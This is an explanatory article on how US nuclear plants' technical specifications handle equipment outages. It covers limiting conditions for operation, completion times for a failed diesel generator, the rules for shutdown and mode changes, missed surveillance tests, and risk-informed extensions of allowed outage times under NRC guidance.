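# Limiting conditions for operation, allowed outage times and enforcement discretion at US nuclear plants, and their use as a model for AI safety frameworks

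## Why a reactor may run for a time without all its safety equipment

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses commercial nuclear power plants in the United States. As of March 2026 the country had 94 operating reactors at 54 plants in 28 states, according to *U.S. nuclear industry* from the Energy Information Administration (EIA). They generate about a fifth of US electricity. The NRC's *Power Reactors* divides them into 63 pressurized-water reactors, which keep the water around the fuel under enough pressure to stop it boiling, and 31 boiling-water reactors, which let it boil and send the steam to the turbine.

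Every US reactor's operating licence includes technical specifications, which set the reactor's operating limits and the actions that the company holding the licence (the licensee) must take when it does not meet one. Under these specifications, a reactor may keep running for a fixed time while some of its required safety equipment is out of service.

### Safety limits and limiting conditions for operation

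The technical specifications exist because of a regulation, 10 CFR 50.36, which stands under the heading *Technical specifications* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. An applicant for an operating licence has to propose them, and has to derive them from its safety analysis, the study that works out how the plant would behave in a set of postulated accidents. If that analysis uses a maximum pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch in the reactor's cooling system, to take the example in an NRC training manual, the specifications will impose a limit of 1,325. For an operating reactor the regulation has five main categories:

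- safety limits, together with the settings of the automatic devices that protect them;
- limiting conditions for operation (LCOs);
- surveillance requirements, meaning the tests, calibrations and inspections that check whether the plant is within its limits;
- design features, such as materials and geometry, that would affect safety if someone altered them;
- administrative controls, which cover management, procedures, record-keeping and reporting.

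A safety limit is a bound on an important process variable, such as pressure, that protects one of the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity. If the reactor exceeds it, the licensee must shut down rather than make repairs at power, notify the NRC, and establish the cause. It may not restart until the Commission authorizes it. The licensee must set automatic protective devices to correct the situation before the variable reaches the limit, so a breach means that this protection has also failed.

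An LCO is the lowest level of equipment function or performance required for safe operation. When a plant does not meet an LCO, the licensee must "shut down the reactor or follow any remedial action permitted by the technical specifications" until it can meet the LCO again. The option to take remedial action instead of shutting down is the legal basis for every grace period in the US system.

The regulation does not explain why it treats safety limits and LCOs so differently, but the reason can be inferred. A reactor that has exceeded a safety limit may already have damaged a barrier. A reactor with an unmet LCO is usually running normally, but has lost some of its ability to cope if something else goes wrong. Most of the criteria for what needs an LCO fit this reading. They cover control-room instruments that detect serious degradation of the cooling system's boundary, equipment on the main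 path for dealing with a postulated accident, and anything that operating experience or risk analysis has shown to matter to public safety. The remaining criterion covers the starting conditions that the accident analysis assumes, so some LCOs concern process variables, as safety limits do.

### Two diesel generators and a single failure

Safety systems at a nuclear plant are built as two or more independent copies, called trains, each with its own pumps, valves and power supply. Plants duplicate the equipment to meet the single-failure criterion, a design rule that requires a safety system to still do its job after any one of its components has failed.

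Suppose a plant has two emergency diesel generators to power its safety equipment if the grid connection fails, and either one can supply everything needed in an accident. With both working, the plant still has power for its pumps if the grid fails and one diesel does not start. If a mechanic then finds a cracked part that puts one diesel out of service, the other can still start and carry the load, but the plant has lost its protection against a further failure. If the grid fails and the remaining diesel does not start, the pumps will have no power.

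The NRC explained its reasoning about this state in Generic Letter 80-30, *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), which Darrell Eisenhut, then acting director of its Division of Operating Reactors, sent to every power reactor licensee. He wrote that LCOs preserve the single failure criterion by requiring all the redundant components of a safety system to be operable. The time allowed for repair is therefore "a temporary relaxation of the single failure criterion", long enough to fix the equipment and limited by considerations of overall system reliability. The model specifications attached to the letter allowed 72 hours to repair one of two diesels.

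The phrase "lowest level required for safe operation" can mislead, because the level in the LCO usually includes a spare train. A plant that is one train short of that level still has, in most cases, the equipment it would need in an accident.

The remaining equipment is not always enough, though. Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, a guide for citizens from the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the example of the accumulators in a Westinghouse pressurized-water reactor. These are tanks of borated water under nitrogen pressure that empty into the reactor if a large pipe breaks. Three are enough to protect the fuel, but the LCO requires four because the analysis assumes that one tank's contents will run out through the break. If one accumulator is already out of service, only two are left to cool the fuel, and the plant could miss its emergency-cooling criteria without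 any further failure. The standard specifications allow 24 hours with one accumulator out of service, compared with 72 for a diesel generator. The shorter time fits the larger loss of protection, although other considerations also affect these times.

Whether a train counts as lost depends on the definition of operable. Under the 1980 definition, a component is operable when it can perform its specified function and the power, cooling water, instruments, controls and lubrication it needs can also perform theirs. Read strictly, this means that one failed diesel makes every pump that draws emergency power from it inoperable, and each pump's own LCO then applies. The NRC's model text made an exception if the affected equipment had its normal power supply and everything redundant to it on the other train was operable. If a pump on the other train was also broken, the licensee could not use the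 72 hours and had to begin shutting down. The licensee gets time for repairs because the other train is available, so it has to know the state of that train before relying on it. Eisenhut therefore asked licensees to check their logs both when they found a component inoperable and before they deliberately took one out of service for maintenance.

The single-failure requirement is in the General Design Criteria, an appendix to the same part of the regulations, and the NRC is now revising those criteria. Its proposed rule of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let applicants depart from them without a formal exemption. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters he expects the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The proposal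 would not change 50.36, and Part 53, the newer licensing route for commercial reactors, also requires LCOs, according to the eCFR. Future designs may satisfy the single-failure principle in different ways, but the limits and remedial actions seem likely to stay.

### What shutting down involves

"Shut down" is not a single state. The specifications sort a reactor's condition into numbered modes, and an LCO binds the licensee only in the modes that it names. For a Westinghouse pressurized-water reactor the modes are these:

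| Mode | Name | State of the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | Chain reaction running, power above 5% |
| 2 | Startup | Chain reaction running, power at 5% or less |
| 3 | Hot standby | Chain reaction stopped, coolant at 350°F (177°C) or more |
| 4 | Hot shutdown | Chain reaction stopped, coolant between 200°F and 350°F |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | Chain reaction stopped, coolant at 200°F (93°C) or less |
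| 6 | Refuelling | Shut down, with bolts on the reactor vessel's head loosened |

Boiling-water reactors have five such states and no hot standby. Modes help determine when an LCO applies. The accumulator LCO, for example, applies in Modes 1 and 2, and in Mode 3 while the pressure is above 1,000 pounds per square inch. A licensee that cannot repair its accumulator can bring the reactor below that pressure, and the requirement then no longer applies. Shutting down in this sense moves the plant to a state in which it should not need the missing equipment, but does not repair that equipment.

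Shutting a reactor down takes time. Where the specifications provide no remedial action for a situation, the 1980 model text required a pressurized-water reactor to reach hot standby within 1 hour, hot shutdown within the next 6 and cold shutdown within the following 30, or 37 hours in all. The hazard also continues after the chain reaction stops. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel for a long time, so a shut-down reactor still needs water, pumps and electric power. The NRC (1993) published an evaluation specifically of shutdown and low-power operation, which included operating experience and risk assessments.

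Shutting down also carries risk. Operators change flows, temperatures and pressures across the plant, and any of these changes may set off a disturbance that requires the safety systems while one of them is broken. In February 1982, Unit 1 of the McGuire plant in North Carolina lost its high-head injection, the pumps that force water into the reactor while it is at high pressure. NRC regional staff then asked whether the specifications, by requiring a fairly rapid shutdown in such cases, might push a normally running unit into a less safe condition. The NRC's *Issue 59* notes that in some cases the shutdown may require the equipment that has failed.

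### Comparing the risks

Analysts address such questions with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* page describes the task as working out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. Analysts start from an initiating event, such as a loss of grid power, trace what follows if each safety system works or fails, and multiply the probabilities along each path. The most widely used result is the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated chance per year of severe damage to the reactor's fuel.

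For US reactors, a typical estimate is around 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or one such accident in 50,000 years of running a single reactor. These accidents are too rare to verify the estimate by counting them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* counts one case in four decades in which equipment problems or near misses ended in core damage. The CDF is best used as an order-of-magnitude estimate and as a way to compare plant states.

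At a core damage rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, the chance of core damage in any three days is about one in six million. Losing a diesel generator raises the rate, but only while the generator is out, so the added risk is roughly the rise in the rate multiplied by the time. The NRC calls this product the incremental conditional core damage probability and uses it to judge how long a repair may take. The usual argument for a grace period is that a short enough repair time keeps the added risk small even if the rate rises steeply.

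The argument that shutting down carries its own risk is more contentious, and the calculation behind Issue 59 shows its logic and its weakness. Analysts at the Pacific Northwest Laboratory considered a boiling-water reactor that had lost both systems that pump water into it at high pressure when the normal feedwater supply fails. They compared shutting the reactor down immediately with keeping it at power, and in both cases the danger was a loss of feedwater.

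A shutdown brings its risk once. The analysts put the chance that it would trigger a complete loss of feedwater at *p* = 0.0025. Staying at power brings a risk that grows with time: feedwater fails about 0.58 times per reactor-year, so the chance over a period *t* is 0.58*t*, which for one day is 0.0016. Staying is the safer course as long as 0.58*t* is smaller than *p*, and on these figures that holds for about 1.6 days. The results for core melt follow the same pattern:

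| Course taken | Estimated core-melt frequency, per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Rapid shutdown | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Stay at power 1 day | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Stay at power 1.5 days | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Stay at power 2 days | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

(The analysts then divided the first two figures by 30, on the ground that their source overstated accident rates. The comparison stays as it was.)

This argument supports a time limit, but gives little support for a long one. It also depends on an uncertain value of *p*, which the analysts calculated from two assumed factors of one half and a base figure of 0.01. They reached the base figure by dividing 0.07 events per reactor-year by about 12 shutdowns a year, which actually gives something nearer 0.006. With that figure, *p* falls to about 0.0015, the break-even time drops to a little under a day, and the one-day result changes sign. The NRC staff did not make this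 point, but they stressed how sensitive the outcome was to the assumptions and the data. They concluded that the risk was too hard to quantify, assumed that the change in it would be small, and passed the issue to a project for improving the specifications. They saw a clearer case for letting a plant stay in hot shutdown when the specifications would send it on to cold shutdown.

The same analysis put the cost of a day of shutdown at $300,000, so a licensee that cites the hazards of shutting down also has a commercial reason to judge them large. The hazards were clear at McGuire, but the staff doubted that a longer repair time would help there, because the repair might overrun any limit the NRC set, and the plant would then have to shut down without pumps it needed.

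When a diesel generator fails a test, the operators declare it inoperable, and the plant no longer meets the LCO. The licensee then has a fixed period to repair it, which the specifications call the completion time. If the repair is finished within that time, the reactor stays in Mode 1. If the licensee can see that it will take longer, it may ask the NRC for relief, either through a change to the licence or through a Notice of Enforcement Discretion, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce a particular requirement for a stated period. If the completion time runs out with neither a repair nor relief, the operators must take the reactor down through the modes within a number of hours that the specifications also set.

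## Reading a limiting condition and running its clock

A plant's own technical specifications set how long a diesel generator may stay broken and what the operators must do in the meantime. Many plants take the wording from a template, such as the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse plants, now in its fifth revision (September 2021). The template is binding only where a plant's licence adopts its text, and it puts values that vary between plants in square brackets. The time allowed at a particular plant may therefore differ from the template's.

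Each specification has the same parts. The LCO lists what must work, and the applicability gives the modes in which the LCO binds the licensee. A table then sets out the actions in three columns, which give the Condition, the required actions and a completion time for each action. A Condition is one way in which the plant can fail to meet the LCO. The words AND and OR join the actions, and indentation shows which alternatives belong together. The specification ends with a list of surveillance requirements and an interval for each test.

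Many required actions are not repairs. If one control rod is out of line with its group, the required actions include cutting power to 75% within 2 hours. If the water on the steam side of the plant becomes too radioactive, the crew gets no time for repairs and must have the reactor in Mode 3 within 6 hours.

### The specification for AC power

LCO 3.8.1 covers the alternating-current supply to safety equipment in Modes 1 to 4. It requires two separate circuits from the grid and two diesel generators, four sources in all. At some plants it also requires the automatic sequencers that connect the safety loads to a diesel in timed blocks. The table of actions has eight Conditions:

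| Condition | Equipment out of service | Main required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One grid circuit | Restore it | 72 hours |
| B | One diesel | Restore it | 72 hours |
| C | Both grid circuits | Restore one | 24 hours |
| D | One grid circuit and one diesel | Restore either | 12 hours |
| E | Both diesels | Restore one | 2 hours |
| F | One load sequencer | Restore it | 12 hours (bracketed) |
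| G | Licensee has missed an action or time in A to F | Reach Mode 3, then Mode 4 | 6 hours, 12 hours |
| H | Three or more sources | Begin the default shutdown in LCO 3.0.3 | Immediately |

Some plants have a programme that lets them use the risk to calculate a longer time, up to 30 days. The template offers that option for Conditions A to D and F, but not for E.

While the mechanics work, the crew must also make three checks. Condition B joins these to the repair with AND, so the licensee must complete both the checks and the repair.

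First, within 1 hour and every 8 hours after that, the crew must confirm that the breakers on the grid circuits are correctly aligned and that power is available.

The next required action is the current form of the 1980 rule about broken equipment on the other train. Suppose diesel 1 and a cooling pump on train 2 are both out of service. Within 4 hours of discovering this combination, the licensee must declare the train 1 pump inoperable as well. The pumps' own LCO then applies, with both pumps inoperable.

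The last check is for a fault shared by both diesels. The licensee has 24 hours (a bracketed value) either to establish that the working diesel does not have the same problem or to test it by starting it. The diesel passes if it reaches a steady voltage and frequency from standby. The check is needed because the 72-hour limit assumes that the second diesel works, and bad fuel or a faulty batch of parts could disable both.

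If the crew misses the one-hour grid check, the plant enters Condition G, just as it would if the repair had overrun. If the crew then makes the check, the plant leaves Condition G and the repair clock continues without resetting. Both times in Condition G count from the moment the plant enters it, so a crew that reaches Mode 3 in 3 hours has 9 hours left to reach Mode 4.

Condition H requires the plant to enter LCO 3.0.3, the default for situations that a specification does not cover. It applies when the plant does not meet an LCO and no Condition describes its state, or when the licensee has not completed the actions and the table has no Condition for that. The licensee then has 1 hour to begin action to shut down, and must be in Mode 3 within 7 hours, Mode 4 within 13 and Mode 5 within 37. The 1980 model text also allowed 37 hours in total, but only 1 hour to reach Mode 3.

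Losing more power sources does not always shorten the time allowed to reach Mode 3 in proportion. With both diesels inoperable, a licensee has 2 hours for repair and 6 more to reach Mode 3, or 8 in all. With three of the four sources inoperable, it has 7. The default shutdown continues to Mode 5, where LCO 3.8.1 no longer applies. LCO 3.8.2 applies there instead and requires one grid circuit and one diesel. A plant with two inoperable diesels does not meet that requirement either, so shutting down does not remove the need for repairs.

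The default shutdown rule, LCO 3.0.3, may soon change. The industry's Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF) drafts amendments that many plants can adopt, and one of them, TSTF-585, rewrites this rule. An early draft (TSTF, 2021) proposed giving licensees more time, in specific circumstances, to make repairs, prepare for a shutdown or ask the NRC for relief before starting to shut down. Later versions may differ. The NRC's *Callaway Plant Unit 1, Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-585* (2026) is a request from a Missouri plant to add the change to its licence.

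### Starting the clock

A completion time normally starts when "a senior licensed operator on the operating shift crew" determines that the plant does not meet an LCO and enters a Condition. If a diesel generator breaks on Saturday and fails its test on Monday, the 72 hours run from Monday. Counting from discovery is one way time limits can weaken.

During those 72 hours the plant is not in breach of its licence. LCO 3.0.1 requires the licensee to meet its LCOs except as LCO 3.0.2 provides. Under LCO 3.0.2, a licensee that discovers it does not meet an LCO must carry out the required actions on time, and it complies with its specifications if it does so. Letting the repair time expire is not a breach either, provided that the licensee then follows Condition G. If the plant meets the LCO again before the time is up, or moves to a mode in which the LCO does not apply, the licensee can normally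 drop any unfinished actions.

### A failed diesel, hour by hour

In this invented example, a plant uses the template's values and has no risk-informed programme. At 08:00 on Monday 1 June, diesel 1 fails its monthly start test, and the senior operator declares it inoperable. This puts the plant in Condition B, which sets three deadlines. The crew must check the grid circuits by 09:00, rule out a shared fault by 08:00 on Tuesday, and make diesel 1 operable again by 08:00 on Thursday.

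The crew makes the grid check at 08:40. The next is due eight hours later, at 16:40, although a general 25% allowance on repeated checks lets the crew make it as late as 18:40. At 20:00 the crew starts diesel 2, which reaches the right voltage and frequency. This rules out the shared fault, leaving only the grid checks and the repair.

In the simplest case, the mechanics finish on Wednesday evening. The crew then has to run the diesel to test it, and LCO 3.0.5 allows operators to return inoperable equipment to service for this purpose. If the diesel passes, the plant meets the LCO again and every clock ends. If the mechanics are still working at 08:00 on Thursday, Condition G applies, and the reactor must be in Mode 3 by 14:00 and in Mode 4 by 20:00.

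Now suppose that diesel 2 develops a coolant leak at 10:00 on Wednesday, 50 hours into the repair of diesel 1. The plant enters Condition E and has until 12:00 to get one of the two working. The 72-hour clock from Monday keeps running, and so do the grid checks, but the 2-hour clock governs because it expires first. What happens next depends on when the mechanics finish diesel 1:

| Diesel 1 works again at | State of the reactor | What governs next |
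|---|---|---|
| 11:30 Wednesday | Full power | Condition B, now for diesel 2, until 08:00 Friday |
| 15:00 Wednesday | Power falling under Condition G, still in Mode 1 | Shutdown may stop; Condition B until 08:00 Friday |
| 20:00 Wednesday | Mode 3 | Cooling to Mode 4 may stop; Condition B until 08:00 Friday, but no return to power until diesel 2 works |
| Not by midnight | Mode 4 | Reactor stays in Mode 4 while repairs go on |

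An operator who read only the table for LCO 3.8.1 would get the Friday deadline and the bar on returning to power wrong, because both come from general rules that are not in the table.

### Later failures and changes of Condition

Once a plant is in a Condition, another failure of the kind that the Condition describes does not start a new clock. Diesel 2's failure at 10:00 on Wednesday therefore did not start its own 72-hour clock, which would have run until 10:00 on Saturday. Under this rule alone, the mechanics would have only the 22 hours left on diesel 1's clock.

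The template allows an extension if diesel 2 failed while diesel 1 was still out of service and remains out of service after diesel 1 returns. The new deadline is the earlier of 24 hours after the original deadline (08:00 on Friday) and 72 hours after discovery of the later failure (10:00 on Saturday). The Friday deadline applies here, which gives the mechanics 46 hours from that discovery to repair diesel 2. Because the 24 hours always count from the original deadline, alternating failures of the two diesels cannot keep the plant in Condition B for more than 96 hours.

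Some completion times do not get this extension. A few specifications allow a separate clock for each component, such as each instrument that shows a control rod's position, so no extension is needed. The extension also does not apply to repeated checks, or to times that already start from a later discovery, such as the 4 hours for redundant equipment.

A licensee that shuts down early does not necessarily lose repair time. A shutdown under one specification can take the plant into a mode where a second specification applies, and the plant may not meet that one either. Under wording that one licensee proposed in *Revised Technical Specification Pages*, if the plant reaches that mode sooner than the first specification required, the licensee may add the difference to the time the second allows.

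Moving between different Conditions is harder to control. Go back to Wednesday at 10:00, with diesel 1 still out of service, and suppose that a grid circuit fails instead of diesel 2. Conditions A, B and D now all apply, and their clocks run separately:

- Condition D, for the combination, expires at 22:00 on Wednesday.
- Condition B, for the diesel, expires at 08:00 on Thursday.
- Condition A, for the grid circuit, expires at 10:00 on Saturday.

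The mechanics fix diesel 1 at 21:00 on Wednesday, which ends Conditions B and D and leaves the plant in Condition A until Saturday morning. At 08:00 on Saturday diesel 1 breaks down again, and an hour later the grid circuit comes back. The plant is now in Condition B alone, with 72 hours from 08:00 on Saturday to repair the diesel. It has not met the LCO since Monday, but no clock has expired.

The NRC acknowledges in the template that with such alternation "operation could continue indefinitely without ever restoring systems to meet the LCO", which it calls inconsistent with the basis of the completion times. It requires licensees to have administrative controls that limit how long any continuous failure to meet an LCO can last, but the template does not specify a maximum.

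Earlier specifications did set a numerical cap. Some actions had a second completion time that ran from when the plant first failed to meet the LCO, whichever Condition it was in by then. The NRC approved removing these second limits in 2005, a change that appears in its *Changes related to Section 3.8.5, Distribution Systems* (2015). This moved the cap from the specifications to the licensee's own procedures. A good procedure may work as well as the old number did, but an outsider reading the licence can no longer see the cap.

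Anyone who looks up these conventions may instead find the NRC's *Certificate of Compliance No. 1014, Appendix A*, which covers the HI-STORM 100, a cask system for storing spent fuel. Its section on completion times closely follows the reactor text, but its examples use a "system" or a "component" rather than pumps and diesels, and it has no reactor modes. It also lacks the extension for a later failure, so it is a poor guide to the Friday deadline.

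### Changing mode with equipment out of service

Once the reactor in the example has left Mode 1, a repair to one diesel is not enough to bring it back. LCO 3.0.4 restricts entry into a mode in which an unmet LCO applies. It always permits the mode changes that make up a shutdown or that the required actions demand. For any other change the licensee needs one of three grounds:

- The required actions would let the plant operate in the new mode for an unlimited time.
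- The licensee has assessed the risk, found the change acceptable and put in place any measures needed to manage the risk.
- The individual specification contains its own allowance.

The first ground applies, for example, when one control-rod position instrument per group fails, because the crew can check the rod's position by another method every 8 hours indefinitely. A plant may therefore start up in that state. The first ground does not apply to a broken diesel, which has a 72-hour limit. The second does not apply either, because a note at the head of the actions in LCO 3.8.1 excludes diesels from the risk-assessment route. The specification also contains no allowance of its own. A plant in Mode 3 with one broken diesel therefore has to repair it before starting up, although it could have kept running for up to 72 hours if the diesel had failed at full power.

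The two cases differ because a plant already at power would have to shut down to escape the degraded state, and shutting down has its own risks. A plant that is already shut down can avoid operating in that state by staying shut down.

The list of grounds for entering a mode grew in stages. In June 1987 the NRC sent licensees Generic Letter 87-09, *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications*, which proposed changes to the general rules. The NRC had worked out these changes with the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body. The old rule on mode changes held up startups even where the required actions already made unlimited operation acceptably safe, and specifications made exceptions to it inconsistently. The letter made it a general rule that a plant could enter a mode if the required actions allowed it to operate there indefinitely.

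The risk-assessment route followed in 2003. According to the NRC's *Changes Related to LCO 3.0, Limiting Condition for Operation (LCO) Applicability* (2015), it was justified at Westinghouse plants by a qualitative study of what can go wrong during mode changes and which systems would be available to respond. Because of that study, the route excluded AC power sources, auxiliary feedwater, emergency cooling during shutdown and protection against overpressure at low temperature. The document defers the change for the newer AP1000 reactor, its main subject, because nobody had shown that the analysis applied to that design.

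A smaller gap opened when the NRC let plants end certain shutdowns in Mode 4 instead of Mode 5. LCO 3.8.1 still applies in Mode 4, and Condition G lets the reactor stay there indefinitely. Read literally, the first ground would allow a cold plant with a broken diesel to heat up from Mode 5 to Mode 4. In a 2009 letter about a similar set of changes, TSTF explained that the NRC had asked it to prevent this use of the rule during startup. The Westinghouse template closes the gap with a note on the Mode 4 action that rules out the first ground for entering Mode 4.

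### Equipment that depends on other equipment

Under LCO 3.0.6, when a system fails to meet its LCO only because a supporting system does not meet its own, the licensee follows the actions for the supporting system alone. Without this rule, a single fault could start a dozen clocks at once, and the shortest would govern the plant, because on a strict reading of "operable" a failed diesel also makes every pump it feeds inoperable.

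That could hide a real loss, for example if the system supporting the train 1 pump fails while the train 2 pump is already out of service. The licensee must therefore evaluate, under the Safety Function Determination Program, whether the two faults together have disabled a safety function. If they have, the actions for the lost function apply. In 1997 the NRC approved a change that made this evaluation compulsory, replacing wording that further evaluations might be necessary.

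LCO 3.0.6 does not apply where a required action expressly directs the licensee to declare the dependent equipment inoperable. The 4-hour check in Condition B does this, so the pump's own LCO governed in the example of the pump on the other train.

Two later rules allow a delay before any clock starts. The first covers snubbers, which restrain pipes and equipment in an earthquake. If a snubber is out of service, the licensee may wait up to 72 hours before declaring that the system it protects does not meet its LCO, or up to 12 hours if more than one train is affected. The second covers doors, walls, hatches and similar barriers, and allows up to 30 days as long as at least one train still works and its barriers are intact. Under both rules the licensee must assess and manage the risk.

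### Missed tests

A surveillance requirement normally counts as part of its LCO. A diesel that fails its monthly test does not meet the LCO and, in principle, neither does one whose test is overdue, even if it works. Before 1987 this rule caused needless shutdowns. When a crew found that it had missed a test, the equipment counted as inoperable, and the allowed outage time could be shorter than the time needed to do the test.

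In Generic Letter 87-09, the NRC staff called this treatment "overly conservative". They argued that a missed test leaves the state of the equipment unverified, but that the great majority of tests show the equipment works. They recommended delaying the required actions by up to 24 hours, during which the licensee could do the test or seek a temporary waiver of it.

The letter also resolved a conflict in the old rules. Some tests become due only in lower modes, so when a plant had to shut down, one rule could require it to enter a mode that another rule barred because the tests for that mode were out of date. Holding the plant back would have raised the chance of an upset and put demands on the safety systems, so the letter let licensees pass through or into any mode that the required actions called for. Adoption was voluntary, and the staff left a broader rewrite of the specifications for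 later.

The current rule on missed tests, SR 3.0.3, is considerably looser than the one in the letter. The licensee may delay the missed test for up to 24 hours or the full interval between tests, whichever is longer. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual* lists this among the changes that brought risk assessment into the specifications. The diesel's start test has a 31-day interval, which the 25% allowance extends to almost 39 days. If the crew notices on day 39 that it has missed the test, it may have until day 70 to do it. For the 24-hour endurance run, due every 18 months, the rule would permit a further 18 months.

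The licensee may use the delay only if it reasonably expects the equipment to pass, and beyond 24 hours it must evaluate and manage the risk. Both requirements depend on the licensee's judgement, whereas the 1987 version used a fixed number. If the diesel then fails its test, the licensee must immediately declare the LCO not met, and the 72 hours run from that declaration, even if the fault predates the missed test.

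## Setting the length of time allowed

Most of the time limits in the specifications are round figures, such as the 72 hours for repairing a failed diesel generator, and few were originally calculated from risk. According to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), an appendix to its enforcement manual, they were based on deterministic considerations, engineering judgement, typical repair times and, in some cases, risk. A deterministic rule, such as the single-failure criterion, requires the plant to be able to cope with a given failure, however unlikely.

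Licensees can now replace such a figure in two ways. They can ask the NRC for a permanently longer time and support the request with a risk assessment, or they can adopt a programme under which they calculate the time themselves whenever equipment is out of service.

### Judgement and typical repair times

In practice, engineers choose from a few customary times. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.177, lists them as 8, 12, 24 and 72 hours, 7 days and 14 days. Keeping to these values makes work easier to schedule and audit. The times should also be consistent with one another, so that a licensee never gets more time with several trains out of service than with one of them. LCO 3.8.1, for example, allows 72 hours when one diesel generator is out of service and 2 hours when both are.

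Setting a completion time by judgement is still a decision about risk. The NRC acknowledges that the extra risk of operating with an unmet LCO may not have been quantified, but it treats the completion time as the limit on how much of that risk is acceptable.

Typical repair times are the weakest of the grounds for setting a limit, because they measure how fast mechanics work and are poor evidence of how dangerous the wait is. If most diesel repairs take two days, a 72-hour limit will rarely force a shutdown, but this does not show that the third day is safe or that a fourth would be dangerous. Repair times are also more likely to lengthen limits than to shorten them. The NRC accepts a repair that needs longer than the completion time as a reason to request a change, while a licensee whose repairs get faster has little reason to ask for less time.

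A fixed time still has practical advantages. An operator can look it up at any hour, and an inspector can check compliance by comparing it with the time elapsed.

### The risk of a single outage

To put a number on the wait, analysts use the incremental conditional core damage probability (ICCDP):

ICCDP = (CDF with the equipment out of service − baseline CDF) × time

Both frequencies are rates per year, so the time must be in years, and the result is a plain probability.

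A hypothetical plant has a baseline core damage frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year, about half the typical US estimate. With one diesel generator out of service, the frequency rises to 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Each day without the generator therefore adds about 8 × 10⁻⁸ (3 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 365) to the chance of core damage.

| Time with one diesel out | ICCDP |
|---|---|
| 72 hours | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7 days | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
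| 12 days | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 14 days | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30 days | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 122 days | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The same 72 hours can carry very different risks at other plants. If a second plant has a spare diesel, losing one might raise its CDF by only 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. A third plant with an unreliable grid connection might see a rise of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Over three days, the probability of core damage would rise by 4 × 10⁻⁸ at the second plant and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ at the third, or 60 times as much under the same limit.

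Analysts do a similar calculation for the large early release frequency (LERF), the estimated chance per year of a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate. Its limits are ten times lower. The calculation matters most for equipment such as containment valves, whose loss may hardly change the chance of core damage.

The NRC uses two versions of the baseline, which can give different answers for the same diesel. For a permanent change, nobody knows what else will be out of service when the diesel fails, so in Regulatory Guide 1.177 the NRC has the licensee assume the expected average level of outages for other equipment. A request for enforcement discretion concerns one known outage, so the NRC removes that average from both frequencies and counts only the equipment that will actually be out.

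### Extending a fixed time permanently

Since the mid-1980s, the NRC has granted changes to specifications based partly on PRA evidence. Most of the proposals were to lengthen a completion time or the interval between tests. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using PRA more widely to improve safety decisions and reduce unnecessary burdens on licensees.

The NRC puts the policy into practice through two guides. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 2018) covers changes to a plant's licensing basis in general. Regulatory Guide 1.177 applies the same approach to completion times and test intervals. Neither is binding, but a licensee that uses another method has to show that the method supports the findings the NRC must make.

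Under both guides, a change should comply with current regulations unless the licensee also requests an exemption. It should preserve defence in depth, meaning several independent ways of preventing or limiting an accident, and keep sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk should be small, and the licensee should monitor the effects afterwards.

The NRC uses two kinds of limit to judge whether an increase in risk is small. Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets limits on the rise in the plant's average yearly CDF. A rise below 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year counts as very small. If the rise is between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year, the NRC will consider the request if the plant's total CDF is below 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year. If the rise is above 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year, it normally will not. Regulatory Guide 1.177 adds a limit on each single use of the longer time, and the NRC regards an ICCDP below 1 × 10⁻⁶ as small.

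That per-use limit dates from the 2011 edition. The NRC's notice *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021) issued a second revision, which changed the guidance on defence in depth and the terms for judging a PRA, among other things. A licensee preparing a request now would use the limits in the second revision.

By the 2011 figures, the hypothetical plant could extend the allowed outage time for its diesel generator from 72 hours to 7 days, with an ICCDP of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. An extension to 14 days would slightly exceed the limit.

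The yearly effect depends on how often the diesels are out. Suppose the two need four repairs a year between them, averaging a day and a half. The guide lets analysts assume that the average repair lengthens in proportion to the completion time, so the average would rise to three and a half days and the yearly total from 6 days to 14. The 8 extra days raise the average CDF by about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which the NRC classes as very small.

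But licensees often want the extension so that they can do planned maintenance while the reactor is running. If this plant also moves a five-day overhaul of each diesel from the refuelling shutdown to power operation, the added outage time totals 18 days. The rise in CDF is then 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and the plant's total risk becomes part of the decision. The NRC also expects the licensee to assess the effect on shutdown risk, since the diesels would be available for more of the refuelling period.

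The licensee must meet three requirements, which the NRC calls tiers. The first is to meet the numerical criteria. The second is to identify other equipment whose loss would be dangerous while the diesel is out, and to restrict those combinations. The third is to have a programme that assesses the plant's actual state as work proceeds, because nobody can list every dangerous combination in advance.

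Some choices in the analysis can bias the result. Analysts have to assume how long repairs will take under a proposed limit, because there are no records yet. If a licensee also uses newer, lower failure rates for the proposed limit but leaves the old ones in the baseline, a longer outage may appear to reduce risk. The NRC therefore asks licensees to use the same data for both cases.

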